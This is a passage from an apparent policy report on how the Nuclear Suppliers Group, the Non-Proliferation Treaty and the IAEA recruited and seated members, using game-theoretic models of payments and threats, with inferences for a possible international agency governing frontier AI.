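| Pakistan | In the nuclear market by the mid-1970s | Still outside | 51 years so far |

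Some waits were shorter in practice than they look. The NSG did not control inverters until 1992, so before then it had little reason to recruit a state that made inverters but nothing more specialised. South Korea and Brazil joined within four years of the 1992 rules.

Still, the ability to supply rarely determined when a state joined. Acceptance of the group's aims seems to have mattered more. China joined the NPT in 1992 and, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), issued its own regulations on nuclear exports during the 1990s. Its entry into the group in 2004 confirmed a change in policy that had already begun. France's decision to join the treaty also removed the old obstacle within the group to requiring full-scope safeguards as a condition of sale, a rule the group adopted in 1992.

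The United States actively recruited suppliers after the Cold War. Gheorghe lists Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa as successes, and India, Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea and Pakistan as failures. But recruiting suppliers doesn't explain all the growth from 26 members to 48, since Malta, Iceland and Cyprus are not major nuclear exporters. The group's admission criteria also cover states that controlled goods pass through, which gives members a reason to include small countries with ports.

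Joining the group did not guarantee that a supplier would show restraint. China has continued to sell power reactors to Pakistan since 2004, although Pakistan does not accept full-scope safeguards. China says that agreements from before 1992 cover the sales. Hibbs (2011), in *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, reports that some participants in a workshop on the group thought negotiating an exception for Pakistan would take too much effort for so little trade.

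Older members have also defied objections from other members. In January 2001 Russia sent nuclear fuel to India after 32 other members had said that the shipment would contradict its commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. The other members could object through the group, but they could not use it to stop the delivery.

China's admission also did not end the complaint that export controls are unfair to developing countries. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that China itself submitted UN General Assembly resolutions making this complaint. The Assembly adopted them in 2021, 2022 and 2024 with growing support.

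### Competition among suppliers

Gheorghe offers a general theory of why the group's membership matters. As more suppliers enter a market, each becomes more afraid of losing a sale, and buyers can play them off against each other. To win, a supplier may offer a lower price, a better reactor or weaker safeguards, all of which can help a buyer that wants a bomb. The number of ways to choose *r* competing bidders from *n* suppliers is *n*!/(*r*!(*n* − *r*)!). A buyer with ten possible suppliers can choose four bidders in 210 ways, and an eleventh supplier raises this to 330, although the buyer may need only one lenient supplier.

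India used this competition skilfully in the 1950s. While the United States was preparing to offer India a research reactor, the head of India's nuclear programme, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow. India also told Britain about its negotiations with France, and in 1955 obtained a British reactor design that was better than the French one. India resisted international inspection of its nuclear imports.

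Suppliers can prevent such bargaining by forming what Gheorghe calls a cartel, in which they all impose the same conditions. Only great powers have the economic and military strength to hold one together, in her view, and their success depends on two features of world politics:

- **The number of great powers.** A single one can press suppliers without having to coordinate with an equal. Two can each watch the suppliers in their own camp. With three or more, agreement becomes harder and each is more tempted to leave the work to the others.
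- **The intensity of their rivalry.** Great powers that feel seriously threatened by each other have reasons to undermine each other's controls, while milder rivals can cooperate.

Gheorghe tests the theory on a record of nuclear sales from 1939 to 2014, covering 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. Seven of the ten states that ever acquired nuclear weapons did so between 1945 and 1974, when superpower rivalry was intense and no effective cartel existed. Two more acquired them between 1975 and 1990, when she judges the rivalry milder. From 1991 to 2014, when the United States was the only great power, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave them up.

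The pattern fits, but ten weapons states are a small sample, and the NPT and IAEA inspections were also restraining proliferation alongside the NSG. Individual deals provide more direct evidence. In the mid-1970s, the United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer of a reprocessing plant to South Korea in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors unless the deal ended. This joint pressure blocked South Korea's attempt to acquire the plant.

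Gheorghe's account fits the years after 1977 less well. She calls the NSG of the late Cold War "highly effective", yet Stewart finds that it held no full meetings and had no dual-use controls. They disagree partly because Gheorghe's figures cover sales of whole facilities, which did become rare. The group could obstruct the sale of a complete reprocessing plant, but Pakistan built its enrichment plant with parts sold by firms in member states.

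The theory also does not easily explain why the meetings stopped. The Soviet Union wanted to continue them, and the most determined objector was France, a US ally, so superpower rivalry was not the main reason. Rivalry did matter in the Pakistani case, when Britain was wary of approaching Moscow. In 1991, the absence of a rival great power made it easier for Washington to strengthen the group, as Gheorghe expects, but in Stewart's account Iraq's programme and the change in French policy mattered at least as much.

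Applying the theory to AI is an inference, but if it holds, an agency would have to distinguish new suppliers from new great powers. Admitting a new maker of chips or models could reduce the competition its members face. A new great power would be harder to absorb, because even as a member it could resist pressure from the others and protect suppliers that broke the rules. China is now the main source of open-weight models, and intense rivalry between it and the United States would weaken an agency whether China was a member or not.

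### An exemption instead of a seat

As China grew stronger, Washington valued India more, and the Bush administration wanted to resume nuclear trade with it. The 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards, which the United States had promoted, blocked this because India had nuclear weapons and would not open all its facilities to inspectors.

In 2008 the NSG exempted India from the rule, though members must regularly tell the group which transfers to India they approve. Some members objected to the exemption, and Hibbs (2024) reports that the United States put direct pressure on them. Supporters called the decision a singular exception. Critics could fairly reply that the group, formed because of India's nuclear test, was now relaxing its rules for India.

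The exemption gave India much of what it could have wanted from membership. India has since signed nuclear cooperation agreements with at least ten of the group's members. Hibbs thinks membership would do little more for India's access to reactors or fuel, and that India's rules on who pays after an accident have held back foreign projects more than its absence from the NPT has. Membership would bring India prestige and a part in writing the group's rules.

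India and Pakistan both applied to join in 2016. The group met in Seoul that June and decided only to keep discussing the participation of states outside the NPT, as World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reported. Rafael Grossi, a former NSG chair who now heads the IAEA, worked with US officials on criteria that would let India in and could apply to later candidates. One government, which the EurAsian Times (2026) identifies as China, objected on procedural grounds, and others thought the criteria favoured India over Pakistan.

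Neither application has succeeded. India's government told parliament in July 2025 that its bid was still under consideration (Department of Atomic Energy, *India's Application for Membership to the NSG*, 2025). It understood that no member explicitly opposed India, though some raised procedural objections because India had not signed the NPT, which the government said it had no plans to do. India was still collecting expressions of support in June 2026, when Slovakia promised a "constructive approach" (India Gazette, *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*).

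The group last admitted a member, Serbia, in 2013 and has made no decisions on membership since 2018. Applications from Jordan and Namibia are also waiting. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), delivered to the NPT review conference that May, covers revised control lists, a workshop with industry and a seminar for African states, but mentions no new members.

### How one member can keep a supplier out

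The NSG decides by consensus, so an applicant needs every member's agreement. If each member independently had a 2 per cent chance of objecting to an applicant, the applicant would have an 87 per cent chance of entering a group of seven (0.98⁷) but only a 38 per cent chance of entering a group of 48 (0.98⁴⁸). Each enlargement can therefore make the next one harder, though these figures are only illustrative because real governments influence each other.

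Many states joined under the consensus rule, so the rule does not prevent growth by itself. It becomes a serious obstacle when a member has a particular reason to keep an applicant out. In 2016 China insisted on common criteria for all states outside the NPT, and it would not accept India without also opening the way for its ally Pakistan. By some accounts, China was the only member that blocked India's entry.

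China's expected objection may also spare other governments from having to defend their own doubts in public. Hibbs reports that several important suppliers do not want to admit either country now, although some of them officially support India in principle. They doubt that the applicants share the group's aims. India joined three other export control groups between 2016 and 2018, and an official from an NSG government told Hibbs that India had been "difficult" inside them.

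The order of entry matters because every new member gains a veto. If India entered first, it could block Pakistan indefinitely. The members could make India promise not to vote on Pakistan's application, but that would weaken the consensus rule on a major decision. Admitting both at once would avoid the problem, but it would mean accepting Pakistan, which passed enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

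Consensus also protects concessions the group has already made. The group could not revoke India's exemption if even one member objected, so India can wait for membership with little risk of losing its access to nuclear trade. Hibbs found in 2024 that neither India nor China was pressing the group to decide quickly.

Any government can commit to the NSG's guidelines without joining by writing to the head of the IAEA, and the NSG then keeps it informed of changes. Members get another supplier to limit its exports without giving it a veto, but that supplier has no vote on the rules it follows.

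An AI agency could offer new suppliers the same status while its members debated full membership. It could also admit states by majority vote, though the United States or China might refuse to found an agency that could admit the other's allies over its objections. The NSG's experience suggests that if the founders insisted on consensus, capable suppliers could remain outside for decades because of disputes that had little to do with what they could supply.

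## Payments and threats: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A single objection can keep an applicant out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is open to any state that accepts its obligations. The NPT's sponsors had to persuade more than a hundred governments to join and give up a weapon that the sponsors themselves meant to keep. They relied on payments, threats and a common treaty text to different degrees in different states.

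### How the treaty grew

*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023) traces the treaty to a bargain over West Germany. In the early 1960s, the United States was trying to set up a nuclear-armed force within NATO. Moscow objected because such a force might help West Germany acquire nuclear weapons. In talks from 1964 to 1966, the two governments agreed to leave existing arrangements in Europe alone and to deny West Germany a nuclear capability of its own. This allowed them to promote a general treaty together.

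The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. Parties without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty recognises only five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China.

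Mexico, Senegal, Morocco and other states that did not want nuclear weapons ratified the treaty quickly, and most members of NATO and the Soviet bloc were also ready to join. Others waited decades. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined in 1991, France and China joined in 1992, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined after agreeing to give up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

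The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years* also lists South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, as a non-member.

### The condition for joining

In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) offers a mathematical model of who joined and on what terms. It begins with two neighbouring states that are rivals. Let *z* be the stake in their rivalry, meaning what one gains and the other loses if only one of them has nuclear weapons. Let *c* be the cost of building them. There are three possible outcomes:

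- If neither state builds weapons, each gets 0.
- If both build them, neither gains an advantage and each has spent *c*, so each gets −*c*.
- If only one builds them, it gets *z* − *c* and its rival gets −*z*.

When *z* is larger than *c*, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by building weapons whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither built them than that both did.

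The treaty's founders can change a state's incentives by offering a payment *a* if it joins and disarms, and threatening a penalty *d* if it stays out. The payment might be reactor fuel or military protection, and the penalty might be the loss of nuclear imports.

Suppose the rival stays out and builds weapons. A state that joins gets the payment but suffers the disadvantage, for a total of *a* − *z*. If it stays out and builds weapons too, it gets −*c* − *d*. It will therefore join if

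*a* − *z* ≥ −*c* − *d*, which rearranges to ***a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c***.

If the rival joins and keeps its promise, a state that also joins gets *a*, while one that builds weapons outside the treaty gets *z* − *c* − *d*. Joining is at least as good if *a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*, which is the same condition.

The right-hand side is the state's compliance cost, which is what it gives up by renouncing the weapon. The left-hand side is all the payments and penalties the founders can offer or threaten. A dollar of payment affects the state's decision as much as a dollar of penalty, but the two affect the founders' budget differently.

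A state might also join, collect the payment and build weapons in secret. If inspectors fail to catch a cheating state with probability *q*, and the founders pay no more than they need to, the penalty for cheating must be at least (*z* − *c*)*q*/(1 − *q*) + *d*. With *z* − *c* = 4 and *d* = 3, the minimum penalty is 7 if inspectors miss half of all cheating states and 4 if they miss a fifth. It rises with *d* because a state that joined mainly out of fear receives a smaller payment and so has less to lose if caught. An agency that recruits by threat therefore needs stronger enforcement against its own members.

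### Common terms and separate bargains

The founders could offer every state the same terms. That requires only one negotiation, but terms generous enough for the most reluctant state would overpay all the others. The founders could instead bargain with each state separately and pay each no more than necessary, but that would require many negotiations.

For example, suppose three states need payments of 1, 2 and 6, and each agreement costs the founders 2 to negotiate. (These numbers are invented and do not come from Verdier.) A single treaty that paid everyone 6 would cost 20. Three separate agreements would cost 15. A treaty that paid everyone 2, with a side agreement giving the most reluctant state another 4, would cost 14.

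Verdier shows that a mixture like this is best for the founders when negotiating costs are neither very low nor very high. States with low compliance costs join on the treaty's terms alone, while those with moderate costs also get separate bargains. The founders leave out the states with the highest costs because no offer worth making would persuade them to join. They penalise these states to keep the threat credible to everyone else.

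The record roughly matches this pattern. Peru and Bolivia needed little beyond the treaty. Norway and the other European members of NATO had US protection, and most of Eastern Europe had Soviet protection. Egypt gave up the idea of building a bomb after US diplomacy that included reassurances about Israel. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan received US mediation and money.

Bringing India into the treaty would have required too large a concession. India's condition for joining was disarmament by the nuclear powers, but the superpowers were protecting dozens of other states with the same weapons. If they had disarmed to satisfy India, those states might have reconsidered their own membership. Concessions to one group of outsiders can thus undermine the benefits that keep another group in.

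### What diffusion does to the price

Under the condition *a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*, the spread of the technology can also make a founding club more expensive to enlarge. Building the capability gets cheaper, so *c* falls. New suppliers let outsiders replace what the founders withhold, so *d* falls too. Either change raises the payment each state needs, and the spread also increases the number of states that need one.

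The following illustration, again with invented numbers, keeps the stake *z* at 10 throughout.

| Stage | Capable states | Cost *c* | Penalty *d* | Payment needed per state | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few states can build it | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| The capability spreads | 15 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 60 |
| Outsiders find other suppliers | 25 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 150 |

The total rises thirtyfold because there are five times as many states and each needs six times as much. If each new member were worth 5 to the founders, they would pay at the second stage but not at the third. Diffusion would first have given them more reason to enlarge the agency, then made enlargement too expensive.

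We can only infer whether an AI agency would face such a sharp increase. The cost of matching last year's AI frontier falls quickly, which suggests a falling *c*. The penalty would depend largely on how long the founders controlled chips that outsiders could not buy elsewhere. The stake might fall as well, since a capability that everyone has gives nobody much advantage, but it could rise if AI became more important to military power.

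Verdier assumes that every state's stake and costs are common knowledge, that everyone believes the founders' promises and threats, and that each state has only one rival. The last assumption is a fair approximation for Argentina and Brazil but a poor one for AI, where companies and armed forces compete across the world.

Verdier also counts the value of each member separately, so leaving out one state does not reduce the benefit of having the others. That may be reasonable for nuclear weapons, because a bomb in India does not cancel the benefit of South Korea's restraint. It would be much less reasonable for an agency that tried to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. One capable outsider could defeat that purpose, so the agency could not leave out the states that are most expensive to recruit.

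Above all, Verdier treats the founders as a single player. If they were divided, an outsider penalised by one founder could turn to another for help, and *d* might fall almost to zero.

### Testing the model on ratifications

Verdier tested the model on data showing whether and when 157 countries ratified the treaty, leaving out the five recognised nuclear powers. All but six had ratified by the end of the period studied. The test used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how a country's characteristics change the rate at which countries still outside the treaty join it.

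| Characteristic | Change in the rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| Long-running rivalry with another state | −41% |
| Defence guarantee from a superpower | +71% |
| Membership of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty for the Americas | −57% |
| Higher income per person* | −35% |
| Larger population* | −23% |
| More US aid per person* | +4% |
| The years 1991–2002 | +131% |

*An increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of the spread between countries.

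The results for rivalry and defence guarantees fit the model well. The slower ratification by large, rich countries also fits, because Verdier takes wealth and population as signs that a country could more easily afford nuclear weapons. However, those countries also tended to have larger nuclear industries to open to inspectors, which may have made them hesitate even if they did not want a bomb.

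The guarantees are weaker evidence than they seem that states joined the treaty in return for benefits. NATO existed for almost twenty years before the treaty, so the United States did not offer its protection in exchange for ratification. The guarantees reduced allies' need for nuclear weapons, but this was mostly a by-product of the Cold War. The founders of an AI agency could not count on existing commitments, made for other reasons, to provide so much of the incentive to join.

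Verdier has no ready explanation for why countries under US protection through the Rio Pact joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty more slowly. One possible reason is that Latin American governments had negotiated their own regional ban on nuclear weapons in 1967. The small effect of aid is also fragile, since it appeared only after Verdier removed a measure of democracy from the analysis.

In the model, a rival's decision does not change the condition for joining, but in the data, countries were somewhat more likely to ratify if their neighbours had, although the statistical evidence is weak. If states do wait for each other, founders may be able to bring in two rivals together with what it would take to bring in one.

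Verdier found that countries ratified the treaty in 1977–91 at about half the rate of the years before and after. The Nuclear Suppliers Group held no full meetings during roughly the same period, and Verdier argues that penalties for staying out had become less threatening. Part of the slowdown probably happened simply because the countries still outside in 1977 had already declined to join for several years. But that cannot explain why ratification sped up again after 1991. The end of the Cold War might, but the group resumed full meetings at almost the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate in the data.

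### Why two rivals acted together

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) uses another game-theoretic model to suggest why the Soviet Union and the United States behaved like a single founder even though they were enemies. Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its friends have nuclear weapons. Then France and China acquired them and became much harder for their superpower allies to manage.

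In a roundtable on Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Coe restates the argument. If the United States let its allies build nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would let its own allies do the same. Neither side would gain much over the other, and both would lose influence over their newly armed allies, so they would do better to stop every other country from building the weapons.

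Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty had to be both a grand bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb willingly because others did too, and a cartel that the nuclear powers imposed. Scholars had usually described it as one or the other. Some states would have built weapons even if others did not, so the superpowers had to coerce them. They could manage this only because most other states complied voluntarily.

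To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke its rules, and the data supported their predictions. They also found that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons to any state, including some it only suspected of interest. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, whereas earlier studies had found little effect.

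The historian Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded but doubts that their experience of unruly allies was the reason. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), he argues that Moscow's main concern was always Germany, and that Washington changed course once Soviet missiles could reach the United States. If unruly allies did bring the superpowers together, the United States and China might cooperate on AI only after their own partners had acquired dangerous systems. If mutual vulnerability was the cause, they could cooperate sooner, provided that each believed the other could do it serious harm.

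Nuti also points out exceptions. The Soviet Union resented India's criticism of the treaty in 1967–68 because it might encourage West Germany to stay out. By the time India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the German question seemed settled and India was a useful counterweight to China, so Moscow did not criticise the test. The United States made a similar exception for Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, because it wanted Pakistan's help in the war. By Verdier's account, it maintained full military aid until 1990.

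Still, the cooperation survived some very bad periods. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the superpowers worked together at the treaty's 1985 review conference, when their arsenals were near their Cold War peak. McDonnell's case studies suggest that rivals cooperate more readily when neither expects to gain on the other, when leaders think far ahead and when cheating is hard to hide. A treaty that restrained third countries met the first condition better than one that restrained the superpowers themselves would have. An agreement on frontier AI would probably have to restrain its founders as well, so it could be harder to reach.

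### Pressure on South Korea and Taiwan

A founder can combine a threat with an inducement, as the United States did to stop South Korea from buying a French reprocessing plant. It threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction in South Korea, and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea dropped the purchase. The United States put similar pressure on Taiwan in 1975–76.

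Such successes are unusual. Sanctions succeeded in three of the 22 cases Miller examined in which a weapons programme had already begun. Miller argues that a threat of sanctions works if the target believes it and depends heavily on the threatening country for trade, aid or military protection. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for all three. They had also started their programmes before Congress made sanctions more automatic in the 1970s, so the pressure surprised them. Governments that started later expected sanctions and had decided that the bomb was worth them.

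Matthew Fuhrmann, another contributor to the roundtable, explains that the low success rate is misleading because the 22 cases leave out governments that never started a weapons programme for fear of sanctions. The point is sound, but it makes the effect of threats hard to measure, because a government deterred by the threat of sanctions looks the same as one that never wanted the bomb.

Miller considers payments less effective than sanctions. Coe replies that the two work in similar ways, since payments make restraint more attractive and sanctions make defiance less attractive. He thinks payments failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive the benefits whether or not they stopped their nuclear weapons programs. If Coe is right, an AI agency could not attract members with benefits it also gave to outsiders.

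Payments and threats also burden the founders in different circumstances. If a payment works, the founders have to deliver it, possibly for decades, whereas a threat burdens them when it fails, because they must then carry it out or lose credibility. A club can therefore bear the risk of threatening a few isolated holdouts. If diffusion produced dozens of determined holdouts, the club might have to carry out many threats at once, doing growing damage to its own trade.

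### Were payments and threats necessary?

Sweden ended its weapons programme with much less pressure. In 1963, its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons quickly and easily but had no desire to. He said the decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them, and he hoped an agreement among the great powers would spare his government the choice. The treaty gave Sweden what it wanted by binding West Germany, which no payment to Sweden alone could have done.

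Even this example is contested, because *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) includes Sweden among the countries that the United States coerced or persuaded to give up nuclear programmes. Erlander's remarks suggest that persuasion mattered less than the wider settlement, though they do not rule it out.

Many other states may have forgone nuclear weapons for reasons unrelated to the founders' offers. An essay in American Affairs notes that Spain and Japan could build them but are content with US protection, and that Vietnam has refrained to avoid upsetting China. Other governments may regard nuclear weapons as illegitimate or have no use for them. On this view, the treaty mostly recorded decisions that states would have made anyway.

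Verdier's model can accommodate much of this by treating a lack of interest as a low stake and an ally's protection as a payment, even if the ally had other reasons for providing it. Coe and Vaynman's theory requires most states to comply willingly. But a model that counts every motive as a payment or a loss could explain any outcome. The more specific predictions of Verdier's model, such as slower ratification by countries with rivals, are a better reason to take it seriously.

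Norms are the hardest motive to fit into an account based on payments and threats. Verdier found no sign that countries joined faster as the total number of members grew, which counts against simple peer pressure. But norms could also work by supporting threats. Fuhrmann suggests that the treaty made sanctions easier to justify by setting out what states should not do. If so, norms and threats reinforce each other, and it would be harder for an agency to carry out its threats if outsiders thought its rules were unfair.

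Apparent agreement can also conceal pressure. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a formal vote against it, after the United States had its ambassadors in every member state lobby for the extension. In H-Diplo/RJISSF's *Roundtable 15-35* (2024), Miller cites 1995 as a case where US coercion mattered more than a recent book on the subject allowed.

### When the founders' leverage declines

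The changes in the illustration above have begun to appear in the nuclear market. During the Cold War, the superpowers dominated the sale of reactors. Anderson and colleagues report that of the 33 foreign-built reactors started after 2000, the United States has supplied only four, while China and Russia have supplied 19. In 2014 the United States wanted a binding promise from Vietnam not to enrich uranium, but had to settle for a non-binding statement because Japan and Russia would sell reactors with fewer conditions. In the model's terms, the penalty for refusing US conditions had fallen.

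Payments have risen as well. In 2023, as North Korea's arsenal grew, the United States promised South Korea closer consultation on nuclear matters and more visible deployments of its forces. In return, South Korea reaffirmed promises it had already made. Anderson and colleagues describe the United States as having to "pay more" for the same restraint.

The founders have also stopped acting together. Russia helped to negotiate limits on Iran's nuclear programme and supported UN sanctions against North Korea, but it now buys weapons from both countries for its war in Ukraine. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes how Russia and China once supported pressure on the two states but now obstruct it. It also cites US decisions that damaged trust, including withdrawal from the Iran agreement in 2018 and air strikes on Iranian nuclear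 sites in 2025. The last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation*.

In May 2026, the parties to the NPT ended their review conference without an agreed statement for the third time in a row. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reported that the conference's president called the result "disastrous for this regime". North Korea is still the only state to have left the treaty. Disputes among the founders and complaints about disarmament have made the treaty harder to strengthen, but they have not so far led to mass withdrawal.

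One likely reason is that nuclear weapons are still difficult to build. A government that loses faith in the treaty needs factories, specialists and years of work to build a bomb, and other states may notice and intervene in the meantime. The cost *c* has stayed high even where the penalty *d* has fallen. An AI agency might lack that protection. If its founders quarrelled when a capable model was cheap to train or free to download, members could leave almost as soon as they had a reason to.

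## Seats for the most advanced: the founding of the IAEA

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, and no other state can join them by becoming more capable. The IAEA, whose inspectors check compliance with the treaty, is more flexible. Almost any state can become a member, but some seats on its governing board go to the members with the most advanced nuclear technology. In principle, those seats can pass to other states as the technology spreads.

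### From eight drafters to more than eighty states

President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953. Under his plan, the countries with the most nuclear material would give some of it to a common pool for peaceful use. The Soviet Union replied that governments should first renounce nuclear weapons, and in the summer of 1954 the United States decided to go ahead without the Soviet Union.

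According to the US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), the United States first chose Britain and Canada, its closest nuclear partners, as fellow drafters. It then added France and the two chief uranium producers, Belgium and South Africa. Australia and Portugal followed, so that the group included every large producer outside the Soviet bloc. Half of the eight founders therefore owed their places to uranium, and the United States had co-opted the main suppliers before the agency existed.

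Late in 1954, US officials considered adding Brazil and India to the group, which had no member from Latin America and only Australia and South Africa to represent Asia and Africa. They recognised that other states would support a broader group more readily, but thought eight members were already rather many for drafting a text. The pressure for legitimacy was not yet strong enough to change the group's membership.

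The Soviet Union changed its position in July 1955, offering to take part and to contribute 50 kilograms of nuclear material. On 1 October it proposed a meeting that would include itself and Czechoslovakia. The United States sent its own invitations that month to keep the Soviet Union from taking the initiative, and added Brazil and India to the list. Soviet membership mattered to the United States because, as Fischer explains in a history of the agency, there was little point in giving up American material to reduce the superpowers' stockpiles if the Soviet Union gave nothing.

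The eight had planned to finish the text themselves and then ask other states to accede to it. At the UN General Assembly that autumn, many governments objected that this gave them too little say in the drafting and in how the agency would be run. The group then promised a conference open to all prospective members. Most of these states expected to receive nuclear assistance and so to be inspected, but inspection was not their main complaint at this stage. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) quotes the chief US negotiator, who said the main disagreements were over the governing board, the agency's budget and its relationship with the UN.

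The twelve states met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956 and approved a new draft of the agency's statute. The conference followed in New York from 20 September to 26 October. Bechhoefer and Stein, who advised the US side in the talks, count 82 participating states, while Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, counts 86 from the conference's list of delegates. Seventy states signed the statute on the last day, and it came into force on 29 July 1957.

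The United States limited even this conference to members of the UN or its specialised agencies, which left out communist China, North Korea and East Germany.

### The rule for reserved seats

The drafters had the most trouble agreeing on the Board of Governors, which would run the agency between annual meetings of all the members. They considered giving larger contributors more votes, but experts could not find a good way to compare contributions of different materials. They also considered permanent seats for the United States, Britain, France and Canada. The State Department history records objections that other states would probably develop important nuclear programmes in time, that a permanent member might contribute little, and that all eight drafters wanted a permanent seat.

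Their draft of August 1955 proposed a Board of 16. Five seats were for the main contributors of nuclear material and technical help, five for producers of uranium and similar materials, and six for states that the whole membership would elect. Israel complained that no other major international organisation used "so tortuous a method".

India then proposed dividing the world into eight regions, and the twelve states based their final rule on this. Each year, the outgoing Board designates the five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", counting a state's production of natural uranium and thorium as part of the test. The Board also designates the most advanced member in each region not represented among those five.

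If there are *N* worldwide seats and their holders come from *r* regions, the rule produces *N* + 8 − *r* seats. In 1957 the five worldwide seats went to the United States, Canada, Britain, France and the Soviet Union, which came from three regions, so the rule produced 5 + 8 − 3 = 10 seats. The five regional seats went to Brazil, India, Japan, Australia and South Africa. Three more seats were reserved for other uranium producers and a supplier of technical assistance. The membership elected another ten states, bringing the total to 23.

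The states that drafted the rule benefited from it. By Fischer's account, nine of the twelve could expect a continuous seat and the other three a seat every second year. Japan was the only other state with a continuous seat. India, which the United States had left out a year earlier, helped write the rule that gave it a lasting place.

The twelve also dropped a requirement that states holding reserved seats contribute to the agency. Denmark and Iran tried to restore a version of it at the conference, but the sponsors withdrew the proposal after South Africa objected that contributions would be hard to evaluate. An advanced state could therefore help govern the pool without contributing to it.

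### Did the seats follow the technology?

Members have raised the number of worldwide seats twice. An amendment that took effect in 1973 raised it from five to nine and abolished the separate seats for uranium producers. West Germany and Italy were then among the designated members. A second amendment raised the number to ten when China joined.

China's case shows both the strength and the limits of the rule. Technical rank could not get China a seat while the political questions remained open. The government in Taiwan represented China in the agency until 1971, and Beijing decided to join only in 1983, fifteen years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty had recognised China as a nuclear power. But once China joined in 1984, its rank mattered immediately. The Board recommended an extra seat "unanimously and even without any discussion", according to Mayhew. China took its place that year, although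 the amendment adding the seat did not come into force until 1990 according to Mayhew, or 1989 according to the IAEA. Without the extra seat, China would presumably have displaced one of the nine states already there.

India kept its seat after it tested a nuclear device in 1974, and it has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It therefore helps govern the inspectors while remaining outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The IAEA's rule gave a capable state a seat whether or not the others approved of its policies. Fischer points out that the wording does not mention peaceful technology, so in theory a state with only a military programme could qualify.

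The reserved seats have seldom changed hands. The Latin American one went to Brazil in 1957, Argentina in 1963 and Brazil again in 1973. South Africa lost its seat in 1977 in a dispute over apartheid, not its technical rank, and regained it in 1995. Otherwise, every state that could expect a continuous seat in 1956 still had one when Fischer wrote in the 1990s. In 1969 the United States described the holders as "11 de facto permanent members".

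A state could keep its seat even if others overtook it technically, as Australia did in South-East Asia and the Pacific. Indonesia had three research reactors and was debating a large power programme. Fischer notes that Australia had no nuclear power plants and only one research reactor, but it was an important uranium producer, and the drafters had made uranium production count towards a seat.

### What the other members gained

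States without advanced technology or uranium proposed most of the amendments at the 1956 conference. Bechhoefer and Stein report that about half of the amendments put to a vote passed. Those that passed gave the General Conference, where every member has a vote, the power to discuss any matter within the statute, make recommendations and approve the choice of director general.

These states had much less success with the Board. Liberia proposed making Africa and the Middle East separate regions and lost by 31 votes to 15. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for two guaranteed elected seats for the existing combined region. Their proposal failed on a tied vote of 26 to 26. The conference rules, which the twelve had drafted, required a two-thirds majority to change the twelve's text. The conference then approved the whole article on the Board by 71 votes to 1.

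The General Conference also remained the weaker body. It can reject the Board's budget but cannot rewrite it. The Board approves inspection agreements and judges whether a state has broken them. A Polish proposal to let the Conference set the agency's general policy lost by 37 votes to 24.

India had more influence from inside the drafting group. It warned that letting a few industrialised countries dominate the Board would create a "colonial situation" in the atomic age. It obtained wording that limited inspectors' powers to those relevant to a particular project, though it did not stop inspections. At the conference, India also attacked a provision requiring states to deposit surplus plutonium with the agency, and France and Switzerland worked out a compromise.

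So outsiders did gain some influence in 1956, but they mostly consented to what was decided about who would govern. This committed them to fairly little, because joining the agency legally obliged a state only to pay its share of the costs, and a state that asked for no assistance did not have to accept inspectors. The near-unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that states will let the most advanced members govern an agency with power over everyone.

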